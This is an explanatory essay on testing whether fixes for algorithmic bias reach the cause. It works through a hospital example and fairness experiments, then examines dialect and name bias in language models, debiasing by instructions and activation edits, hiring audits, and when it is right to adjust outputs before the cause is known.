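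On the school data, where priming had biased the guesses against boys, this method predicted the real exam results better than leaving out the sex field, massaging the labels or adjusting thresholds. Scoring the methods against the guesses instead made the older ones wrongly appear better. The comparison gave the new method an advantage, because Adriaensen and colleagues used the real results to estimate how often the guesses were wrong, and the other methods did not use this estimate. In simulations, the new method tolerated small errors in the estimate.

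A cleaner label can share the original label's fault, in which case the test won't reveal it. Exam results, for example, may reflect unequal schooling. In version 2, diagnoses miss the same 120 people as spending does. The cleaner label should therefore come from a different process, such as a home visit.

### Plant a known fault

A team without cleaner labels can test a fix on a fault it creates itself. It takes data it trusts, adds a fault like the one it suspects, applies the fix, and tests the model on people whose data it didn't alter. Ceccon and colleagues added faults in this way to measure the damage, but the method can also measure how well a fix works. If the fix works on this kind of fault, the fixed model should perform nearly as well as a model trained on the clean data, and better than one trained on the faulty data without the fix.

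In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) built software for such experiments and used it to check whether Blum and Stangl's theorem, which assumes unlimited data, holds for realistic amounts. They chose the case where a minority's positive cases are missing at random and equalized odds should recover the best classifier. They simulated people with three features, 20% of them in the minority, and made the recorded label disagree with the best decision 40% of the time. They then deleted a share of the minority's positive cases from the training data and measured how often the model constrained to equalized odds agreed with the best classifier on new people.

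With 300 training records, the two agreed on 84% of people on average. When 90% of the minority's positive cases were missing, they agreed on only about 64% of the minority. With 3,000 records, average agreement rose to 94%, but the model without the constraint still did better when no more than 20% of those positive cases were missing. Agreement reached 98% only with 30,000 records, even though the model was simple, with seven parameters. Adjusting thresholds gave similar results. The label noise was severe, so a hospital with more reliable records would probably need fewer.

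Experiments with the same software show that a fix can easily fail when the planted fault or the population changes. The team set the minority's base rate at 50% and the majority's at 80%, and deleted 40% of the minority's positive cases. The constrained model then made the best decision for only 42% of the minority, worse than a coin toss. The constraint also failed when labels were wrong more often in one group than in the other. In both cases the best classifier violates equalized odds, so no amount of data would help.

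Synthetic people are simpler than real ones. *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025) instead starts with real datasets that contain little discrimination, adds label bias or selection bias, and tests reweighting, massaging and leaving out the group attribute. How well each fix worked depended on the type of bias and on other characteristics of the dataset, so a team should add the bias to data that resemble its own. *No evaluation without fair representation* (2026), by the same researchers, extends the approach to how label and selection bias distort the evaluation itself.

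An experiment on face images shows how large that distortion can be. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline faces in photographs. They shrank some of the outlines of women's faces and left the men's unchanged. They scored the model by the percentage overlap between its outline and the reference, then compared the average scores for men and women.

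| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured on the faulty outlines | Gap measured on the original outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Three quarters | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

The gap measured against the faulty reference outlines fell slightly while the real gap tripled, so an auditor who had only those references would have reported progress. The model had probably learned to draw women's faces too small, which made its outlines match the faulty references better.

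Fairness constraints didn't correct this fault. With half the women's outlines shrunk, the real gap was 5.5 points without a constraint and between 5.6 and 5.8 with one. Parikh and colleagues reduced it to 0.5 points with a model that learns each group's style of outlining, then outlines everyone in the style of the group with the better labels. This required knowing which group's labels were better. When the model inferred that from the training data, the gap fell only to 4.2 points. On images of skin lesions, the constraints cut the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 points to about 13.5, and the style method cut it to 6.7.

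Overall accuracy is a poor guide to fairness in these experiments. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) planted label errors in 15 datasets and tested 22 kinds of model. Leading models coped well with random errors in up to 40% of all labels. But flipping 30% of the labels in a single subgroup, about 7% of a whole dataset, significantly widened the gaps between groups. On two large census datasets, one type of neural network became much less fair with hardly any change in AUC.

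A fix that works on a planted fault can repair that fault, but the real data may not contain it. For example, a hospital that planted version 1's random errors would find that a lower threshold for group B works perfectly, and it would be wrong to expect the same in version 2.

### Take the fix away

A group threshold or a fairness constraint can keep a gap between groups closed while its cause remains. The team can test for this by removing the fix, for instance by restoring one threshold for everyone, and measuring the groups' error rates again. In version 1, restoring the common threshold of 0.5 cuts the number of people selected from group B from 200 to zero. If the hospital had corrected the 120 false labels first, restoring it would have made no difference.

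Undoing a real repair also brings the gap back. If the hospital restored the 120 false labels, its model would fail again, but that is no argument against correcting them. To test the repair, the team should remove whatever compensates for the fault and keep the step it believes it has repaired.

A stricter test of a data fix is to train an ordinary model, with no weights, constraints or group thresholds, on records collected since the fix. Suppose nurses corrected last year's labels by hand, but staff still fail to record 60% of the need in group B. The corrected model works, but a model trained on this year's records would again select nobody from the group, because the nurses corrected one dataset without changing how staff record need.

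The test should measure the gap in the true outcome, because other measures can miss a bias that remains or suggest one that doesn't exist. In version 2, the recorded true positive rates are equal with or without a fix. If one group really is sicker, a difference in selection rates will return even when every step works properly.

The compensation can also be hidden in a deep network's scores. The networks that Lohaus and colleagues studied had in effect learned a separate threshold for each group, and restoring a common cut-off on their output would not remove those learned thresholds. Unprocessing, the method Cruz and Hardt used to remove a fairness constraint from a trained model, goes further by choosing a new cut-off for each group, but it bases that choice on the recorded labels.

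### Count whose errors changed

A gap between two rates can shrink because either rate moved. To find out which one did, the team can list everyone whose decision changed, sort them by group and true outcome, and count how many in each category gained or lost a place. Ionescu and colleagues did a similar count and found that a narrower gap came mostly from extra missed cases in the minority group.

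For example, when the hospital in version 2 equalized selection rates with only 280 places, the count would have shown needy people in group A losing their places, mostly to healthy people in group B. A fix that reached the cause would have moved places from healthy people to needy ones, or let the hospital find more needy people without taking places from others.

The count should include groups that the fix did not target. Jackson and colleagues ran an experiment on census data about unemployment in which label errors affected people by race or by migration status. Fairness constraints helped only when they covered the attribute with the errors. The bias persisted in the groups they left out, and for one racial minority the violation of equalized odds grew by 40%.

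The group with the largest gap can have fewer label errors than other groups. When researchers made label errors more common with age in hospital readmission data, the largest gap appeared among people aged 30 to 40, who had fewer errors. Too many older patients were falsely recorded as readmitted, which distorted the model's false positive rate for younger patients. Correcting only the younger patients' labels would not have fixed the errors that caused the gap.

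Dividing people into finer groups reveals larger gaps. Defrance and colleagues trained an ordinary model to predict who had public health insurance, and measured how far each group's average score was from the overall average. The largest deviation was 4.6% when they split people into two groups, 17% when they looked at several attributes one at a time, and 48% when they combined the attributes. Part of this increase is automatic, because broad averages hide extremes and small groups vary more by chance.

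It also helps to check measures that the fix did not target. Two training methods in the benchmark made true positive rates more equal without aiming to, and the researchers suggest that such methods may act on the bias at a deeper level. The evidence for this is thin, because selection rates and true positive rates often move together and this part of the benchmark had no cleaner labels.

Retraining changes some decisions even without a fix, so counting every changed decision can overstate the fix's effect. The team should also retrain the old model without the fix and count how many decisions change.

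### Repeat at a later date or another site

A team can tune weights or thresholds to suit one set of records. To check whether the fix works beyond that set, the team makes every choice using the earlier data, then runs both the old and the fixed model on later applicants or another hospital's patients. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model had roughly equal error rates across nationalities in its first test, but in the pilot a year later, the bias had reversed direction.

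Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets is no substitute, because both sets contain the same mixture of old and new records. Jackson and colleagues warn that such a split can hide a problem that worsens over time. The experiments behind this warning made label errors more common with age rather than with calendar date, so they support it only indirectly.

Version 1 shows why a compensating fix may stop working. The threshold of 0.2 works only while group B's needy people score above it. If the hospital recorded only 15% of their need the following year and refitted the model, they would score 0.15 and the hospital would select none of them. Better recording would not require the hospital to guess next year's error rate.

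A fixed model may do worse at a new site because the patients differ or because the site defines the outcome differently. Such differences are the more likely reason if the old model got worse by as much as the fixed one. If only the fixed model got worse, the team probably tuned the fix to its first dataset.

A pass can be just as ambiguous, because comparing sites or years doesn't reveal a fault that is the same in all of them. If people in group B have no access to a clinic this year or next, in this town or the neighbouring one, version 2 will pass every comparison that uses recorded labels. The true outcome therefore has to be checked at a new site as much as at the old one.

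### Repeat with other random seeds and samples

Two models trained in the same way can treat the same person differently because of variance and random choices during training. A fix may therefore appear to work when the new model is better only by chance. Narla cites a 2019 comparison of fairness methods in which the results depended on how the researchers split the data.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this instability. They used bootstrapping, usually with 101 redrawn training sets, and asked how often two of the resulting models would agree about a person. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models select the person and $B_0$ do not, the share of pairs that agree is

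$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

The score is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. For random forests trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, roughly half the people scored below 0.7, which corresponds to a split of about 82 models to 18. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so which prediction they got was close to chance.

Gaps between groups were unstable as well. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models had very different error rates for the same group. Averaged over many simple models of the COMPAS data, the false positive rates of white and non-white defendants differed by 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Error rates were also nearly equal between groups in most of the other benchmarks, including one with 244,107 mortgage applications, where false negative rates differed by 0.7 points between Hispanic and other applicants.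 An exception was an older census dataset on income, where the gap between men and women was 6.3 points and hardly varied.

These results cast doubt on many published fixes, since removing a gap that was mostly chance doesn't show that a method works. They don't refute ProPublica's finding about COMPAS, because they concern new models trained on the data, not COMPAS's own ratings. They also rely on recorded labels, and a model's predictions can be perfectly consistent but wrong about everybody. An agency normally uses one model, so the people it judges are affected by that model's gap, whatever the average across models would have been.

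A team can test a fix by resampling its training data about 100 times and training two models on each version, one with the fix and one without. If the fix narrows the gap by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points across the pairs, the team has little evidence that the fix does anything. Training 1,000 pairs would not change this, because resampling the same records adds no new people.

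The choice of test set also adds uncertainty. If the test set contains 100 people with the outcome in each group, and the model finds about 70% of them, the difference between the two true positive rates has a margin of error of about 13 points. A 10-point gap on one such test set might therefore be due to chance. Redrawing the test set as well as the training set includes this uncertainty in the result.

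An effect that passes all these tests is statistically real, but the fix may still consistently hide the fault. In version 2, for example, equalizing selection rates closes the gap every time.

### Which test suits which cause

| Suspected cause | Most useful test | Sign that the fix reached it | Sign that it only closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few cases from one group | Other samples, then a count of errors | The group's errors fall and vary less between retrained models | The other group's errors rise |
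| A model too simple for one group | Count of errors on new people | The group's errors fall without new errors elsewhere | Errors move from one group to the other |
| Inputs that reveal too little about one group | Count of errors, using a cleaner outcome | The model ranks more of the group's needy people above its healthy ones | The extra people selected are mostly healthy |
| Label bias | Cleaner outcome, or a planted fault if there is none | The gap narrows by the cleaner labels | The gap narrows only by the recorded labels |
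| A wrong target | Cleaner outcome | People with equal scores have equal need in every group | Errors are equal only in predicting the target |
| Selection bias | A random sample of the population, or another site | The gap stays closed there | The gap reopens or reverses there |
| A faulty process that still continues | Removing the fix and training on new records | An ordinary model treats the groups equally well | The gap returns |

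### A protocol for a team without clean labels

Most teams have only recorded labels. Software can flag suspicious labels by finding cases where a model confidently disagrees with them. Parikh and colleagues adapted such a method to their face images, training on part of the data and checking the rest. The estimated error rate for women was 3.1% when they shrank none of the women's outlines, 9.3% when they shrank a quarter and 15.0% when they shrank half. The estimate for men stayed near 3%. The signal weakened when they shrank every woman's outline, because the model then learned the error as if it were correct.

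The running example is beyond the reach of this method. In version 1, the model considers it more likely than not that each of the 120 missed people is healthy, so it agrees with their false labels. In version 2, it is certain of it. The hospital has to examine people, as follows:

1. Write down which fault the fix should correct and which harm should fall as a result.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, including people the model did not select. Use a list that covers people without files, such as an insurer's membership list.
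3. Have staff establish each person's true outcome in the same way for both groups, without seeing the score or the recorded label. Have a second examiner repeat some of the cases.
4. Calculate the error rates of the old and the fixed model on these people, weighting the results if some kinds of people had a higher chance of being in the sample.
5. Keep the sample out of training, and draw a new one after any major change.

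The second step matters because auditing only the selected people would reveal no problem in version 2, where all 80 people selected from group B need care.

The size of the sample depends on the precision the team wants. Adriaensen and colleagues use a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the truth. To estimate a share to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $\gamma$, a team needs

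$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$$

people. Suppose the hospital wants to know, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, what share of group B's needy people its records miss. The formula gives $50 \times \ln 40 = 184.4$, so it needs 185 people. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

All 185 people must actually need care. Only a fifth of group B does, so the hospital would have to examine about 925 people, nearly the whole group, to find them. The formula is conservative. Under the usual approximation for percentages, 97 people who need care would be enough, which would take about 485 examinations.

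Sampling only the people without a recorded need requires fewer examinations, provided the hospital trusts its positive records. In version 2, group B has 920 such people. If staff examine 200 of them at random, they will find about 26 who need care, or 13%, with a margin of about 4.7 points. That implies 120 missed cases among the 920, give or take 43. The model selects the 80 recorded cases, so its true positive rate in group B is between 33% and 51%. If staff also examine 200 of the 800 people in group A without a recorded need and find nobody who needs care, the hospital has probably missed no more than 12 people there, and the true positive rate is at least 94%. These 400 examinations would be enough to establish a large gap between the groups that does not appear in the hospital's records.

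The fixes can then be tested on the same people. Equalizing selection rates would reach only about three of the 26 needy people whom staff found in group B. Using the questionnaire with correct labels would reach about 23.

The audit's estimate will be wrong, however large the sample, if many of the sampled people refuse a visit or if the examiners overlook the same illness in the same group. Examinations also can't establish some outcomes. A bank, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it would have to lend to a small random share of the people its model rejects to find out.

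## Do fixes to language models reach the source of their bias?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. After this stage, called pretraining, developers train it further on example answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers. The finished model can read a résumé and reply "yes" or "no" even if nobody trained it on past hiring decisions. The fixes from the earlier sections have rough counterparts for language models.

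| Fix in an ordinary predictive model | Counterpart in a language model | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold adjustment | An instruction in the prompt, or a filter that blocks some answers | The model and its training text |
| Retraining | Further training on preferred answers | The original training text |
| Data correction | Removing, rewriting or adding training text | Any bias that later training adds |
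| Leaving out the group field | Editing the numbers inside the model that represent race or gender | The training text, and any bias that does not depend on those numbers |

The hospital's model in the running example is an imperfect comparison for a language model. The hospital could correct a patient's label or move a threshold, but a language model learns from billions of sentences that nobody wrote as labels, and usually answers in words instead of scores. Developers also rarely publish the training text, so outsiders can't inspect it for faults.

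Researchers mostly test finished models on pairs of texts that differ only in a name or a dialect. Two résumés that are identical except for the name are equally good, so these tests can reveal unequal treatment without anyone knowing who would have done the job well, but they can't show whether the model picks good candidates.

### Where the bias enters

Some of the bias probably comes from the training text. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, note that the web contains mocking imitations of African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. Developers filter out openly racist text but have no comparable filter for prejudice against a dialect. Their filters can even make the bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that they disproportionately remove text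 in the dialect, which makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

The most direct test of this explanation would be to correct the training text and retrain a large model from scratch. This is also the fix most likely to reach the cause, but none of the experiments in this section tried it.

An approach that takes less computing is to follow a bias through the later stages of training, which is possible with the OLMo models because the Allen Institute for AI publishes them at several stages. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used pairs of sentences to measure how often a small OLMo model favoured a stereotype, where 50% would mean no preference. The later stages hardly affected the figure, which was 59.1% after training on example answers, 59.9% after preference training and 59.4% after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning.

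Later training can also add bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested a larger OLMo model on hiring and found that age bias worsened significantly when developers trained it on example answers. A small difference in how the model treated Black applicants disappeared at the same stage. The paper stresses that this is only one model, but the result shows that correcting the original training text might not be enough.

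*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), by contrast, found that each later training stage made models more likely to infer that a worker was a woman. By the last stage, the odds were 3.14 times those of the original model, but the differences between occupations persisted. For example, if the original model took 60% of nurses and 5% of mechanics to be women, and the odds rose by that factor for both, the figures would become 82% and 14%. The average would change a great deal but the stereotype would remain, much as adjusting a threshold leaves the order of people within a group unchanged.

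### What preference training changed

The idea that later training hides a bias instead of removing it comes largely from Hofmann and colleagues. They gave twelve models short texts in African American English or standard American English, in prompts that never mentioned race, and compared which adjectives, jobs and verdicts the models associated with the speaker. In one version, they paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard American English translations that had the same meaning.

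The models associated speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for the dialect and 62.1% for standard English. For murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide a case this way, so the figures measure an association rather than a likely error rate in court.

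To examine preference training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect indicated race, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that human feedback reduced the bias only when the prompt named the group, but OpenAI may also have made other changes between the two models.

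Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran similar tests on 19 newer models, up to GPT-5. One experiment changed only the name in 211 short biographies, and the other rewrote texts in African American English. All 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. For Arab names the difference was 7.6 points. But all 19 called the writer less hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 points.

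Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors look for most often and left the rest. Racial bias is easy to notice when a model scores "Lakisha" lower than "Emily", but harder to recognise when the model penalises someone's grammar. If so, the developers closed the measured gap without removing the harm, and an audit of names would indicate that the model treats minorities well.

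The evidence for this is stronger for dialect than for the other name effects. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but by only 1.2 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in only one model. The models also learn from similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The dialect effects are far larger, but the hireability result rests on 15 pairs of short introductions that Törnberg constructed. There was no third, informal version in standard English, so the comparison can't separate a racial penalty from a penalty for informal writing. Hofmann and colleagues tested that alternative on the older models and found it could not account for their results.

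Training aimed at the dialect itself has had mixed success. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, trained a model to score tweets in dialect for traits such as intelligence and politeness the same way it had scored the standard versions. This reduced the difference for some traits when the model rated each tweet separately. The improvement did not hold consistently when the model rated both versions side by side, where the bias had been larger to begin with. The training had brought the scores closer in one kind of question without removing the association behind them.

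### Instructions and filters

An employer who uses a commercial model can't retrain it but can tell it to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring. They gave models real résumés, varied the names, and compared how often the models recommended an interview.

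In a simple version of the task, the anti-bias instructions brought the differences close to zero. The researchers then kept those instructions in the prompt and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With a description of Meta, the racial gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was between 6 and 9 points.

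When the commercial models were asked to explain their reasoning first, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These changes could not have been predicted from the wording, so an employer who tested an instruction in one prompt would learn little about how it works in another. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites an experiment in which an instruction to ignore content related to discrimination could even widen a racial gap.

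When gaps appeared, they always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the praise of diversity in Meta's description was the cause, but removing it made little difference. The direction of the gaps counts against the simplest version of the hidden-bias account, in which the instructions only hide a prejudice learned from the web. On that account, we would expect the prejudice to return when the instructions failed, but the models favoured the groups that employers have historically rejected more often.

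A filter on the output can block an insult, but it can't catch a biased rejection, because the rejection contains nothing offensive and the bias shows only when someone compares many decisions. Reading the model's explanations doesn't help either. Karvonen and Marks searched such explanations for mentions of race or gender and found none, even among 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group.

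### Edits inside the model

Karvonen and Marks's alternative was to change the numbers that a model computes as it reads, called activations. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so that moving along it makes the internal state more typical of texts about men or about women. The edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on invented texts that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group.
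2. Take the difference between the two averages, rescale it, and call the resulting direction $u$.
3. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads a new résumé, set its activations $v$ to the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u.$$

The term $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the activations' position along the direction. If texts with white names average 3 and texts with Black names average 1, every résumé gets a value of 2. The researchers do this for race and gender at every layer of the model.

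They tested the edit on four open models, since it requires access to a model's internals. It cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. The loss in general ability varied, with scores on a broad test of knowledge falling by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models.

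This edit comes closer to the cause than an instruction does, because it acts on a step between the name and the decision and keeps working when the prompt changes. It is similar to removing the group field and its proxies, which was enough in version 1 of the running example but did not help in version 2, where 120 people had no records to read. The edit also leaves the training unchanged, so the gap would return if someone switched it off.

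The success may not carry over to other biases. The tests covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, without detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that roughly halved racial bias but worked poorly with new prompts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that adding a direction to the activations changed six models' preference for standard English more than prompting or light retraining did. But the study measured which continuation of a text the models preferred, and a model could become more willing to write in a dialect while still judging its speakers harshly.

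### Do the indirect tests matter for decisions?

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence both for and against the view that the stereotyped associations in language models affect people. The study covered eight models that had been through preference training. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on existing tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

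They then adapted a psychological test of association. The model receives a list of words and has to write one of two group terms after each. If $N$ counts the pairings, the score for gender and science is

$$\frac{N(\text{girl, arts})}{N(\text{girl, arts})+N(\text{girl, science})} + \frac{N(\text{boy, science})}{N(\text{boy, arts})+N(\text{boy, science})} - 1.$$

A score of 0 means no association, and a score of 1 means a complete one. In a typical answer, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to two arts subjects and five sciences, which gives a score of $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43$. Across 33,600 prompts, the models showed stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

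To see whether decisions followed these associations, Bai and colleagues asked the models to write profiles of two people and assign them to different roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white candidate for an executive one. Biased decisions also appeared for 19 stereotypes, but they were weaker than the associations. Larger models had stronger associations but did not make more biased decisions.

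The association test also doesn't allow a neutral answer. Its strongest racial results came from the words "black" and "dark", which have negative meanings in English that are unrelated to people, and the bias was smaller with African names. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) faces a similar difficulty. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 most strongly matched words from this Dutch street language with the names of people from migrant families. A model could do that because it had learned who tends to use the words, without rating those people lower.

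Bai and colleagues reply that their association scores predicted biased decisions better than an older measure did. But they had designed the decisions to match the associations, so some agreement was likely.

In an audit of hiring decisions, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models screen invented candidates for 6,006 real American job postings. The candidates came in 24,024 pairs with the same education and work history, one with a typically Black name and the other with a typically white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. A field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points among large American employers. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026)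 found higher scores for women in a Japanese setting too, with a significant difference in four of five models.

These results make it unlikely that the associations in Bai and colleagues' test lead directly to rejections of people with Black names. Gao and colleagues think that later training first reversed the gap and then brought it closer to zero. That is plausible, but only one of their models dates from before 2024, and they did not test any model both before and after that training.

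A gap near zero also doesn't mean the name had no effect. The newer model with the fewest disagreements still gave different answers to 547 of the 24,024 pairs, or 2.3%. If half of such cases favour each group, the gap is zero, but some people still lose an interview because of their name.

A model's bias may also depend on whether it judges people one at a time or compares them. Gao and colleagues asked about single candidates, while Bai and colleagues had models divide roles between two people. Kondapally and colleagues found more dialect bias in direct comparisons. An employer who asks for a ranked shortlist should therefore test rankings, because a good result on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence about them.

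The studies support different answers for names and for dialect. Later training has changed models' decisions about résumés with different names, sometimes too far, and stereotypes in word tests are a poor guide to who gets an interview. The claim that training left the bias in place is more convincing for dialect, because models penalise it when judging hireability and professionalism, which an employer might ask them to do. Few people write a résumé in dialect, so this bias matters more when a model reads chat messages, interview transcripts or social media posts.

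Even for dialect, the bias is not always hidden. Kondapally and colleagues found that the bias grew when the prompt named the dialect, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues had seen in older models. If later training had simply taught models to be careful when race is explicit, naming the dialect should have reduced the bias.

### When the provider replaces the model

A newer model may keep the bias of an older one. Facchini tested this with 248,400 requests in three audits over 13 months. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much, and the founders differed only in name and university. In all 16 runs, founders from elite universities such as Harvard received more money than those from less prestigious ones, and women received more than men.

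The size and form of the preference changed. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the funding amounts would have reported a large improvement, even though the total advantage had more than doubled.

GPT-4.1 behaved differently a year later, although its name had not changed. The elite advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared. The overall pattern of effects differed significantly between the years, but no single change was significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests.

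Facchini doesn't call the preference for elite universities unfair, and an investor might defend it. There is also no sign that the providers tried to remove it, so its persistence isn't evidence that a fix failed. The study shows that switching models is not a fix in itself, and that a good result for one model may not hold for its successor. Three of the four models audited in 2025 were no longer available in the same way a year later. An employer who relies on an instruction or a filter has to test it again whenever the provider changes the model.

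### Evidence from real applicants

All the studies above used invented people or invented decisions. The best evidence about real applicants comes from an older kind of hiring tool, which is not a language model and scores how people play online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, built a separate model for many of the positions and aimed to remove bias from each one before use.

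American regulators check whether any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so it passed. Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately, because the rules apply to individual jobs. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and 5.3% did for Asian applicants.

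Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains how averaging hides this. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20% and 50% for finance jobs. With equal numbers of applicants for each job, the tool recommends 50% of each group overall, even though Black applicants for finance jobs are at a severe disadvantage.

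The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions as often as it recommended the most favoured group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. This count is probably too low, because most applicants did not report their race.

It is unclear why the vendor's fix fell short. The vendor trained each model to tell an employer's current staff from random people in its own database, and the real applicants may have differed from both groups. Using current staff as the standard for a good candidate could also be a reason. The records don't include later job performance, so they can't show whether the games identify good workers or whether a lower recommendation rate reflected a real difference in suitability.

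## When is it right to treat the symptom?

An organisation often finds a gap long before it knows the cause. For example, the records of the hiring tool that Bommasani and colleagues studied could not show why its models recommended Black applicants less often for some jobs. An employer or hospital in that position still has to make decisions every day, and it can either leave the model's outputs alone while it investigates or adjust them first.

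### The case for acting at once

The main reason to treat the symptom is that the harm continues until the cause is fixed. In version 1 of the running example, all 200 needy people in group B go without support for another year if the hospital changes nothing until it has corrected its labels. A lower cut-off would reach them tomorrow at little cost, and the hospital could restore the old one just as quickly if the change proved a mistake. But restoring it would not make up for a year without support for anyone who had lost a place, so this argument is strongest when the hospital can add places.

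Many organisations also can't retrain the model because a vendor owns it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public bodies to insist on contracts that guarantee access to documentation, change logs and independent testing, and let them drop a system without losing essential data. A hospital without such a contract may receive only the scores, and would then be able to change only the cut-off. In version 2, even the model's owner could not correct the cause through software changes, because 120 people have never reached a clinic.

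An interim fix can also produce the evidence needed for a permanent one. With a lower cut-off in version 1, nurses would meet all 200 needy people in group B and could record the 120 missing cases. But the fix can distort later data. If a model predicts hospital visits and the extra nursing prevents some of them, the next model will learn that these patients need little care. The hospital should mark in its records who received support because of the fix.

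### The case against

Once the gap has closed, people may stop looking for its cause. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes something similar in hiring. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave the same video a much higher score after they added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could select every group at the same rate and still choose people for no good reason.

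This example shows that companies can use audits to avoid harder questions, but not that they would have built better tools without the audits. Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

A fix can also hide the gap from later auditors. After the hospital lowers the cut-off in version 1, it selects 20% of each group, so an auditor who compares only decisions will find nothing wrong. The 120 false labels remain, and the gap will reappear unexpectedly if a later team returns to a single cut-off. To keep the gap visible, the hospital can store each person's original score and the decision the old rule would have made.

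Good records and a deadline can keep people aware of the gap and looking for its cause, but they don't help if the fix selects the wrong people. In version 2, equalizing selection rates gives most of the extra places to healthy people. The hospital therefore needs some evidence about the cause before it chooses an adjustment.

### Are error rates a target or a warning?

Anyone who moves a cut-off has to decide what to aim for. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal error rates as a constraint on decision rules. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), which Hardt later wrote with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, is more cautious. Narayanan summarises its position as being that no fairness measure should serve as a constraint, and that a difference in error rates is meaningful only as a diagnostic that may reveal discrimination in the wider decision-making system.

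In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel doubt that error rates are much use even as a diagnostic. They would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with the same risk alike.

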